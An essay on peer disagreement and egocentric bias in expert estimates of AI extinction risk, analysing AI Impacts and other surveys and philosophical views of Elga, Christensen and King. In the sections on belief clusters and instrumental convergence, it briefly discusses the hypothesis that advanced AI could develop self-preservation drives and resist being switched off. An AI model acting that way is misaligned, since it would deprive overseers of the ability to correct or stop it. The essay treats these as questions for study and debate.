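# Peer disagreement and egocentric bias in expert views on AI risk

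## The disagreement among AI experts and two senses of "representative"

Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask what a person should believe after finding out that someone about as likely to be right has reached a different answer. Psychologists study a related problem, egocentric bias, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on one's own views when estimating what others think. Both problems come up in the dispute over AI risk, which here means the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Experts on the different sides know the same arguments and much the same evidence, yet their credences (degrees of belief, stated as probabilities) range from near zero to near certainty.

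The best-known experts hold views across much of that range. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and worries more about centralised control of AI, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes both him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the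 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who holds that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving are in between. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

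Hinton and Hubinger are talking about the next ten years, though, while Yudkowsky is talking about what follows if someone builds a particular kind of machine. Some of the spread could come from people answering different questions. Surveys with fixed wording remove that explanation.

### How opinion is distributed

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In its 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. In 2023 the project contacted around 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. It asked some of them for the chance that future advances in AI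 will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) later compared the views of an audience at Harvard with these figures.

The mean answer is three times the median, which suggests a long upper tail. The answers vary so widely that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots them on a logarithmic scale.

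The newest wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives more detail on the distribution. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

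The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but this is weak evidence of a large shift in opinion. The mean rose by only two percentage points. In 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would have been below 10% if a few dozen of them had answered lower. In 2023, one of the three versions had already produced a median of 10%.

Many respondents who disagree about the probabilities share a good deal of uncertainty, so they don't divide into two camps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

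*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), seems at first to point to a different conclusion. The researchers contacted 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Rather than asking for probabilities, they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3% named existential risk, against 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, a category that may well include some people worried about AI takeover. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were at least as large.

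These results can be consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about something that looks nearly certain. The 2024 AI Impacts respondents showed roughly this pattern as a group. According to Portfolio, 83% of them thought AI-assisted misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan and colleagues measured how respondents prioritized risks, and giving a risk low priority doesn't show how likely a person thinks it is.

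Smaller and newer samples show the same scatter:

- For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts went through a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, a procedure in which panel members answer repeatedly and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to bring catastrophe by 2030. Their bar for catastrophe was far below extinction, however: a million deaths would do, or losses of 100 billion dollars.
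- The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts in 2026 about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to estimate at all, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.
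- Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports.

Neither news report gives a response rate, and samples of 50 and 103 can't say much about where the middle of the field lies.

### Complaints about the surveys

One of two recurring objections is about the wording of the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts' questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and doesn't let them frame the matter differently.

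In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the project asks about extinction-like outcomes in four ways and gets medians of 5% or 10% each time. That helps answer the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't do much to answer Dietterich, since all four versions raise the subject of extinction. Wording does matter elsewhere in the same survey. In the 2024 wave, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave the same chance to every occupation being automated only by 2098.

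The other objection is self-selection, since worried researchers may be more likely to respond than unworried ones. AI Impacts has more evidence to answer this objection. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the headline number was not produced by enthusiasts for the topic.

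But Dietterich's case is different because he read the questions and then declined, and we can't infer the views of people like him from the answers of those who took part. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents. She doubts the figure and expects only a small effect even if it is right. That expectation looks wrong. In 2023, 85% of those invited did not respond, and a tenth of them would be 8.5% of everyone invited, more than half as many people as took part. If they had all answered with numbers under 5%, the median would very probably have dropped below 5%.

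Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the share who put the risk at 10% or more would fall from the reported 40% to about 20%. He thought so large an effect implausible. Applying the same correction to the 2024 wave leaves about 26% of researchers at 10% or more, and 13% at 25% or more. Selection on that scale would move the middle of the distribution a long way, but researchers would still disagree.

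The UCL survey has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which counts only the 4,260 people whose answers the survey team analysed (4.3% of those invited).

### Three quantities an expert may have in mind

An expert who gives a number for AI risk could be reporting a first-order view, which is what the evidence and arguments suggest to them before they consider anyone else's opinion. Or they could be reporting a considered credence, which is what they believe after also taking other people's opinions into account. A field estimate is an expert's belief about how opinion is distributed among colleagues, not about the likelihood of catastrophe, and a survey can show it to be wrong.

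Ruth, an invented researcher, works on reinforcement learning. She has read the arguments for AI takeover and finds most of them weak, so her own assessment of them puts the probability of takeover at 2%. Several colleagues whose judgement she respects have read the same papers and say 20% or 30%. Ruth can't find their mistake and suspects she may have missed something, so she would bet on 6%. When asked what authors at the big conferences think, she guesses that their median estimate is 3% and that hardly anyone is above 25%.

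Now Ruth sees the 2024 results. Her field estimate was badly off, and she should correct it unless she attributes the whole gap to self-selection. Her first-order view stays at 2%, because a histogram of opinions contains no new argument about AI. Whether she should change the 6% is much less clear. She might raise it because a quarter of her colleagues see far more danger than she had supposed, or leave it alone because most respondents don't specialize in the question. In 2023, only 10.3% called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs.

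Ruth's considered credence can also change a good deal when the distribution of credences in the field barely does. This could happen if she learns that the colleague she considers the best judge in her department is at 40%, since that colleague is only one person in a field of thousands.

AI Impacts didn't specify whether respondents should give their first-order view or one already adjusted towards their colleagues' views, so the 1,489 answers are presumably a mix of the two. Anyone who treats them as independent readings of the evidence will count some opinions more than once.

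People also conflate these quantities in public statements, though Aaron Scher of MIRI kept two of them separate on TVW's programme. He gave his institute's view that building superintelligence with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, then cited the AI Impacts median. He described the median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", which omits the half of the question about disempowerment. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, presented his warning as the field's estimate, writing that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade.

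### Two senses of "representative"

Coxon claims that a view is representative, and whether it is depends on who "the people building AI" are. Changing the reference group, the population whose opinion is being estimated, can change the answer enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer from the Harvard event's self-selected audience fell in the 40–60% band. Conference authors had been asked nearly the same question two years earlier, and their median was 5%. The AI Impacts results can't refute Coxon, however. The AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, since those companies now publish less at the six venues. The twelve interviews with company staff released by Palisade Research, a non-profit, don't settle the matter either. According to SMARTmania, Palisade's staff concede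 that they worked through their own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

In this first sense, a view is representative if it is typical of a stated reference group, which we can test by counting how many members hold similar views. Ruth's 2% puts her in the lower half of the 2024 respondents, and many of them hold similar views, while the three professors at Chalmers are far out in the tail of the distribution. But opinion is so scattered that hardly any single number, including the median, represents what the field thinks.

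A view can also be representative of competent judgement, meaning that it is what a competent judge would conclude from the evidence. An expert who says "anyone who looks at this carefully ends up worried" means something like this, and so does one who says that no serious person is worried. Counting how many experts hold a view can't test such a claim, because the typical view can be mistaken. For example, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, so the median dates of 2042 and 2098 are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the differences in definition that AI Impacts mentions. A researcher who gave both dates would be typical and quite possibly wrong about at least one of them.

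So the Chalmers professors' distance from the median does not show that they have judged badly, and a researcher who says 10% gains no authority merely from being in the middle. The two senses are still connected. If the members of a reference group are competent on this question and reached their views more or less independently, the distribution of their opinions is evidence about what a competent judge would conclude. But a survey of conference authors does not show whether either condition holds.

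## Who counts as an equally qualified dissenter

Ruth's colleagues put the chance of AI takeover at 20% or 30%, while she put it at 2% from her own reading of the evidence. How much their dissent should worry her depends on how good they are at judging the question. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are about equally good at judging a question. But philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and the choice largely determines who has any peers in the dispute over AI risk.

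### Two definitions of a peer

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2006, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*) defines two people as peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in "general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness, and freedom from bias" (quoted in King 2012, *Disagreement*).

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines equally qualified dissenters, or peers, by their chance of error. You count a friend as a peer on some claim if you think that, supposing you disagree about it, you are both equally likely to be mistaken. In symbols, P(you are right | D) = P(your friend is right | D), where D is the event that you disagree. Whom you count as a peer may differ from who is one, because you have only your own assessment of other people to go by, and evidence about them can mislead.

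One of Elga's examples shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose your friend is as clever, fair-minded and well read as you are but, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather. You disagree about a claim on a very hot day. Your friend still meets Kelly's conditions, because you have the same evidence and the virtues he lists are general. But if you expected beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, you don't count them as a peer that day in Elga's sense.

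Someone can also be a peer by Elga's definition but not by Kelly's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight factors that affect how well placed someone is to answer a question, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Two people can differ on several of these and still be equally well placed overall. For example, a colleague who has read half as much as Ruth but reasons more carefully might be right just as often as she is when they disagree. People who work on AI have such varied training that few of them can be peers in Kelly's sense, though many might be in Elga's.

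Whether a dissenter counts as equally qualified also depends on whether you ask before or after taking the disagreement into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is very confident that global warming is happening and who thinks that Taylor, who knows the same basic facts, is equally likely to judge the matter correctly. But this person also thinks that if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, there would be a 95% chance that Taylor was the one who was wrong.

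Suppose Taylor gets nine in ten such questions right. If you start out 90% sure of global warming, Taylor's denial should bring you down to 50%. To be 95% sure afterwards, you must have started at about 99.4%. In this example, your advantage over Taylor comes entirely from your confidence in the claim Taylor denies. That may be harmless with global warming, but an expert who is 99.4% sure that AI takeover won't happen could use the same calculation to stop treating almost anyone who disagrees as a peer. Elga avoids this by asking how reliable you thought your friend was before you worked through the issue. If you worked through it years ago, you set that reasoning aside and ask what you would think of your friend without it.

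### What may count against a dissenter

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives a general rule of this kind, which he calls Independence. When I assess how far to trust someone else's stated belief about a claim P, in order to decide whether and how to change my own, I must do so in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief ...".

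Elga's drunk weather forecaster is a simple case of someone you can legitimately treat as less qualified. She has plenty of data but is in no state to interpret it. You may discount her forecast because you can tell that she is drunk without having any opinion about tomorrow's rain. Now suppose that she is sober and says it won't rain. You think it will, so you conclude that she must have made a mistake this time. She may have, but your only reason for thinking so is your own forecast, which she disputes. Christensen points out that a layman who reasoned this way could dismiss any number of experts.

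He also considers a case that seems to break the rule. Suppose my friend and I have equally good records at mental arithmetic, and we split a restaurant bill. I get \$43 and my friend gets \$45. We should each be about equally confident in the two answers. But suppose instead that I worked mine out on paper, checked it, and repeated it several times on a reliable calculator, and my friend claims to have done the same. Most people think I can stay confident in \$43, which looks like simply trusting my own sum.

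Christensen thinks I'm relying instead on the idea that two people who really did all that checking would almost never sincerely announce different answers, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of us is joking, lying or drugged. I can rule out most of these possibilities for myself but not for my friend. I could have reasoned this way before I saw the bill, so the reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being \$43.

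This suggests that experts on AI risk can test a reason for discounting a colleague by asking whether they could have stated it before reaching their own view. Ruth could discount someone who had only skimmed the papers, but not someone merely for accepting an argument she rejects. She also can't claim the exception for careful checking, because nobody has a method for estimating AI risk that is nearly as reliable as a calculator.

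The rule is ambiguous, though. Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean a particular episode of thinking (a token) or a kind of reasoning (a type). Suppose Ruth hears of the dissent, goes through the takeover argument again and finds it as weak as before. She may be able to count the repetition in her favour if the rule covers only her earlier episode of thinking, but not if it covers all reasoning of that type.

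### Disagreement on linked questions

Even someone who follows Independence may have few peers among those who disagree with them. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth would be to get the question right. But she still has her views about souls, the treatment of terminally ill infants and the place of rights in ethics. She and Beth have discussed these questions, and she thinks Beth got most of them wrong. So she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as a peer.

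Beth could object that Ann should set aside all these other views rather than take them for granted, because Beth disputes them too. Elga replies that if Ann did, there would no longer be any fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement. In his analogy, you can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, but not what you would think of her if you ignored your belief that the Earth exists. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen, arguing that nobody can assess peerhood impartially.

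If Ann has no opinion of Beth once she sets the cluster aside, as Elga replies, then she also has no independent reason to rank herself above Beth. Elga also limits the argument to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth shared much of their outlook and differed only about abortion and a few related matters, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer, or nearly one.

Disagreement about AI risk resembles disagreement about abortion in some respects. An expert's credence in extinction from AI depends on whether present methods can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), how soon that might happen, whether such systems would develop aims of their own, and whether people could switch them off. If Ruth thinks a colleague is wrong about all of these, she will expect the colleague to be wrong about extinction too. But some of these questions are about what AI systems can do by a given date,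 and events settle them, so experts can consult a common record that Ann and Beth lack.

Ruth can try a thought experiment from Elga. She imagines that she and a worried colleague face a tricky question neither has considered, such as whether some new training method will make models less likely to resist shutdown. If they disagreed, would she expect her answer to be more likely to be right? If she isn't sure, she is already treating the colleague as close to a peer.

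### Two clusters of belief

A survey can measure how closely experts' answers to the linked questions go together. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) collected responses from 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

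Participants first rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages that Field assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

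He found two clusters of belief. People with an "AI as controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People with an "AI as uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The averages for some of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), were as follows:

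| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

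The figures for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since every average Field gives for them is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example). Most of these researchers came from the same fellowship.

Taken at face value, the results show that the questions are only partly related. The groups differ widely on the off switch but only slightly on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. Field treats two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also don't fit neatly into either cluster. Before reading the passages, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

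So most experts on AI risk are probably closer to the milder version of Ann and Beth than to the original. Researchers at opposite extremes may have hardly any common ground from which to judge each other. But many colleagues between these extremes differ on only one or two of the linked questions, and Elga's argument gives them little reason to discount each other.

### Does ignorance explain low concern?

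Field also offers a reason to discount experts who aren't worried: many of them don't know the safety literature. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match his results.) Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people.

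People who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" were somewhat more concerned about AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

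If Field is right, exposing people to the arguments should make them more worried. The reading passages were a small test of this. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance, and very different passages produced similar responses. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because just 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each passage, and reading one short excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a literature.

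Perhaps concern comes first instead, since people who already fear an AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it, and some make it their job. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a fellowship in the subject, so they were bound to know its vocabulary. They also scored 1.7 points below the academics on whether the risks are overstated, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. Field's correlations pool them with everyone else, and even a handful of people that different could produce much of a correlation as small as −0.23.

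Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

The association probably runs in both directions, but the survey can't show how much runs in each. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. Anyone who thinks that learning more about AI safety would make the sceptics worry ought therefore to explain why learning more about machine learning wouldn't reassure the most concerned.

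Suppose a colleague discounts Ruth's opinion because she has read less of the safety literature than he has. This seems to satisfy Independence, since he can find out what she has read without having any view about AI risk. But the reading may not have made him a better judge of AI risk, just as a person can master the vocabulary of astrology without becoming better at judging whether the planets affect careers. If Ruth thinks the safety literature is mostly speculation, she will give her colleague little credit for having read it, and they will be arguing about AI risk again.

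### How each camp discounts the other

Machine-learning researchers know how present systems work and where they fail. Safety researchers have spent more time on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and are more likely to know the standard replies to common objections. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. They have practice putting probabilities on uncertain events but may have neither kind of specialist knowledge. On short-range questions about AI, they and the experts have been about equally accurate.

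These groups can't be peers in Kelly's sense, because they don't have the same evidence. Whether they are peers in Elga's sense depends on which kind of knowledge makes a person more likely to be right about an AI catastrophe. None of the groups has a track record on that question, so each can favour its own kind.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose own estimate of the risk is 99% according to Field, gives reasons to discount the views of AI risk sceptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes a category of sceptics called "Wrong Experts", who know how to develop AI but not how to make it safe. He compares them to a cement expert, who doesn't necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. He says other sceptics don't know the literature, or have careers and stock options that depend on unobstructed AI development.

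A person could establish any of these facts without first deciding how dangerous AI is, so relying on them doesn't beg the question in the way Christensen describes. But the comparison with emergency exits assumes that AI safety is a proven discipline. We know that fire engineers understand exits because buildings catch fire and people get out. Yampolskiy himself grants that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker and that nobody can yet test their safety. The charge of self-interest applies to safety researchers too, since their salaries and standing depend on people taking the danger seriously.

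His definition of "AI risk denial" is harder to defend. He defines it as denial or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and he finds that consensus mainly in the AI safety community. But people often join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so using their agreement as the standard for everyone else is partly circular.

Machine-learning researchers discount people who worry about AI risk on the grounds that they misunderstand AI. Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought misunderstandings of AI research played a large part in people's concerns about AI risk. Many also described the misunderstandings, and Grace took the main complaints to express a single view. On this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large share of what it can do. It needs closely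 specified problems, and nobody knows how to make it general, so human-level AI must be extremely far off.

The field's own forecasts, such as the median date of 2042 in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, have since weakened this complaint, but it hasn't gone away. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

Grace's 2017 response distinguished more carefully than the complaint did between questions on which the researchers had special expertise and questions on which they didn't. She accepted that they probably knew better than she did about the state of AI and how hard it would be to extend, and she concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. She didn't defer to them about unemployment or other social consequences. She also suspected that they had misunderstood the disagreement.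 They took for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they assumed that worried people must expect dangerous AI soon.

Elga's definition allows for selective deference, since a person can be your peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Safety researchers could defer to engineers about what present systems can do, and engineers could defer to safety researchers about which proposed safeguards have known flaws. But neither group has shown that it is better at turning these judgments into a probability of extinction.

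### When nobody can tell who is better placed

King would say that very few of these people are peers. He counts a dispute as an acknowledged peer disagreement only if the two people really disagree about the same claim, have the same relevant evidence, are equally disposed to respond to it properly, and have good reason to think that they meet these three conditions.

He thinks disputants on a complicated question rarely share all their evidence, even if evidence consists only of arguments that people can state. To make full sharing plausible, he has to imagine two philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of their hours. Sharing everything is harder still if evidence also includes intuitions and experience. An engineer who has spent years watching training runs go wrong can describe them to Ruth, but can't give her the sense of what to expect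 next time.

King argues that we hardly ever face an acknowledged peer, so the argument that disagreement with peers should make us suspend judgement on most controversial matters hardly ever applies. But he warns against concluding that dissent is harmless. It is often unclear whether we are better placed than the people who disagree with us, and he thinks this is enough to call a disputed belief into question.

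The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you should make the same decisions as if their weights were equal. Suppose Ruth and a colleague disagree about a yes-or-no question. She is sure they aren't equals and that the better judge would be right in 70% of their disagreements, but she has no idea which of them is the better judge. Her chance of being right is then the average of 70% and 30%, which is 50%, just as if they were exact peers. If she had independent evidence that made her twice as likely as her colleague to be the better judge, her chance would rise only to about 57%. To remain nearly certain, she would need strong evidence that she is the better judge and that the gap between them is large. Under Independence, she can't get evidence for either from her own reasoning about AI takeover.

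## The case for moving towards one's peers

Suppose that some of the colleagues who disagree with Ruth are her peers, or that she can't tell whether they are. Conciliationists think she should then move her credence towards theirs. Their standard example is the restaurant bill, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007).

### Two answers to one bill

In Christensen's example, my friend and I each work out in our heads how much each person owes on a restaurant bill. I get \$43 and she gets \$45. Nothing in the case favours either answer. When we have disagreed about bills before, she has been right as often as I have. Neither of us is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks it clear that I should become less confident in \$43 and more confident in \$45. He also thinks, though he grants it is less obvious,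 that I should end up about equally confident in the two.

I have learned that at least one of us made a mistake, even though my friend told me nothing new about the bill, which I could see for myself. I have no reason to think the mistake was hers rather than mine.

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, gives figures for a similar case, in which two copy-editors with equally good records count the mistakes in an article. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the remaining 10% of the time, with each right in half of those disagreements. If you are one of them, you should be 85% confident in your count before you hear your colleague's (80% plus half of 10%). If her count then differs from yours, your confidence should drop to 50%, because you are right in only half of the cases where you disagree.

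Estimating AI risk is more like forecasting the weather, an example Christensen also discusses, than like doing arithmetic. Two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and know the same models, but applying the models takes judgement. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks each should move towards the other's estimate, even though the data don't settle whether it will rain.

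Christensen uses a medical example to challenge the "live-and-let-live" attitude that two forecasters who disagree can both be reasonable, so neither has anything to correct. Two doctors examine the same seriously ill patient and consider two theories of the illness. Theory A is simpler, but theory B fits the data better. The first doctor gives A a 65% chance, and the second gives it 35%. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe the excruciating treatment for A while admitting that the evidence supports the second doctor's number just as well. The first doctor should either conclude that the second has weighed the evidence badly or move towards her view. An expert is in much the same position if they recommend costly restrictions on AI because of a 20% risk while granting that 1% is an equally reasonable estimate.

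### The argument step by step

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. Before the dispute, I judged that if my colleague and I disagreed, we would be equally likely to be right.
2. The dispute has given me no reason to change that judgement, apart from the reasoning that my colleague disputes.
3. So I should not think that I am more likely to be right than my colleague is.
4. So my credence should move towards my colleague's.

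The step from 2 to 3 relies on the independence principle, since otherwise I could use the disputed reasoning to judge my colleague less reliable. The step from 3 to 4 relies on what Justin calls First-Order Import, the principle that evidence about how reliably I have judged a question should affect what I believe about the question itself.

Justin illustrates the second principle with a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that at this altitude they may be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Pilots in that condition get such calculations right only half the time. This is not evidence about the fuel, and her calculation may be correct, but most people would want her to become less confident that she can make it.

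King rejects the first premise in most real disputes because he thinks we seldom have good reason to regard anyone as a peer. Richard Foley and Thomas Kelly dispute the second. In a passage Christensen quotes, Foley says that when we disagree, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Kelly asks why I shouldn't treat my colleague's misjudgement of the evidence as a relevant difference between us.

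Christensen replies that her dissent is evidence that she has made a mistake, but also that I have. If my watch shows 4:10 and my friend's equally good watch shows 4:20, I have reason to trust both less, whichever one I'm wearing. A critic could object that my reasoning is part of me in a way that my watch isn't. So Christensen asks what the two meteorologists would have said in advance about who was more likely to be mistaken if one said 55% and the other 45%. They would have said that both were equally likely to be, even knowing that each would have reasoning that seemed convincing. Having that reasoning in mind now is no sign that it is better than the other forecaster's.

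According to Justin's survey of the debate, Jennifer Lackey and Errol Lord reject the independence principle, as Kelly does in later work. David Enoch accepts that I should lose some confidence but denies step 3. He argues that I can only start from my own beliefs, so I may lower my opinion of my colleague's reliability more than my opinion of my own. Michael Titelbaum rejects the last step because he denies that evidence about my reliability should change what I believe about the question.

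### The equal weight view and milder versions

Elga defends the best-known version of conciliationism, the equal weight view. Suppose I learn that someone disagrees with me (D), along with some facts about the circumstances (C), such as how much time each of us had. On Elga's view:

P(I am right, now) = P(I am right | D and C), judged without my reasoning about the disputed question.

If I regarded the other person as a peer before we disagreed, and the circumstances favour neither of us, I should now think we are equally likely to be right. If I regarded them as a better judge, I should think they are more likely to be right. So the equal weight view, despite its name, gives equal weight only to peers.

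In Elga's main argument, you and a friend start out as peers and judge a long series of horse races, without ever learning which horse won. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you could conclude that you were a much better judge than your friend. But you would only have compared your verdicts with hers and assumed that most of the mistakes were hers. Elga thinks it would be absurd to reach the conclusion this way, even if you really are the better judge.

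Whether I can dismiss a peer's answer that looks crazy depends on the circumstances. In a variant of the restaurant case, my friend says that each share is \$450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks I can ignore her answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she probably hasn't made that check. Elga would add that I would have expected in advance to be right whenever her answer struck me as insane. But he also considers the case where my answer strikes her as equally insane. If each of us was right in about half of our past disputes of that kind, I should think us equally likely to be right in this one. An expert who finds a 99% chance of AI catastrophe absurd should therefore ask whether his own estimate of 1% looks just as absurd to someone whose estimate is 99%.

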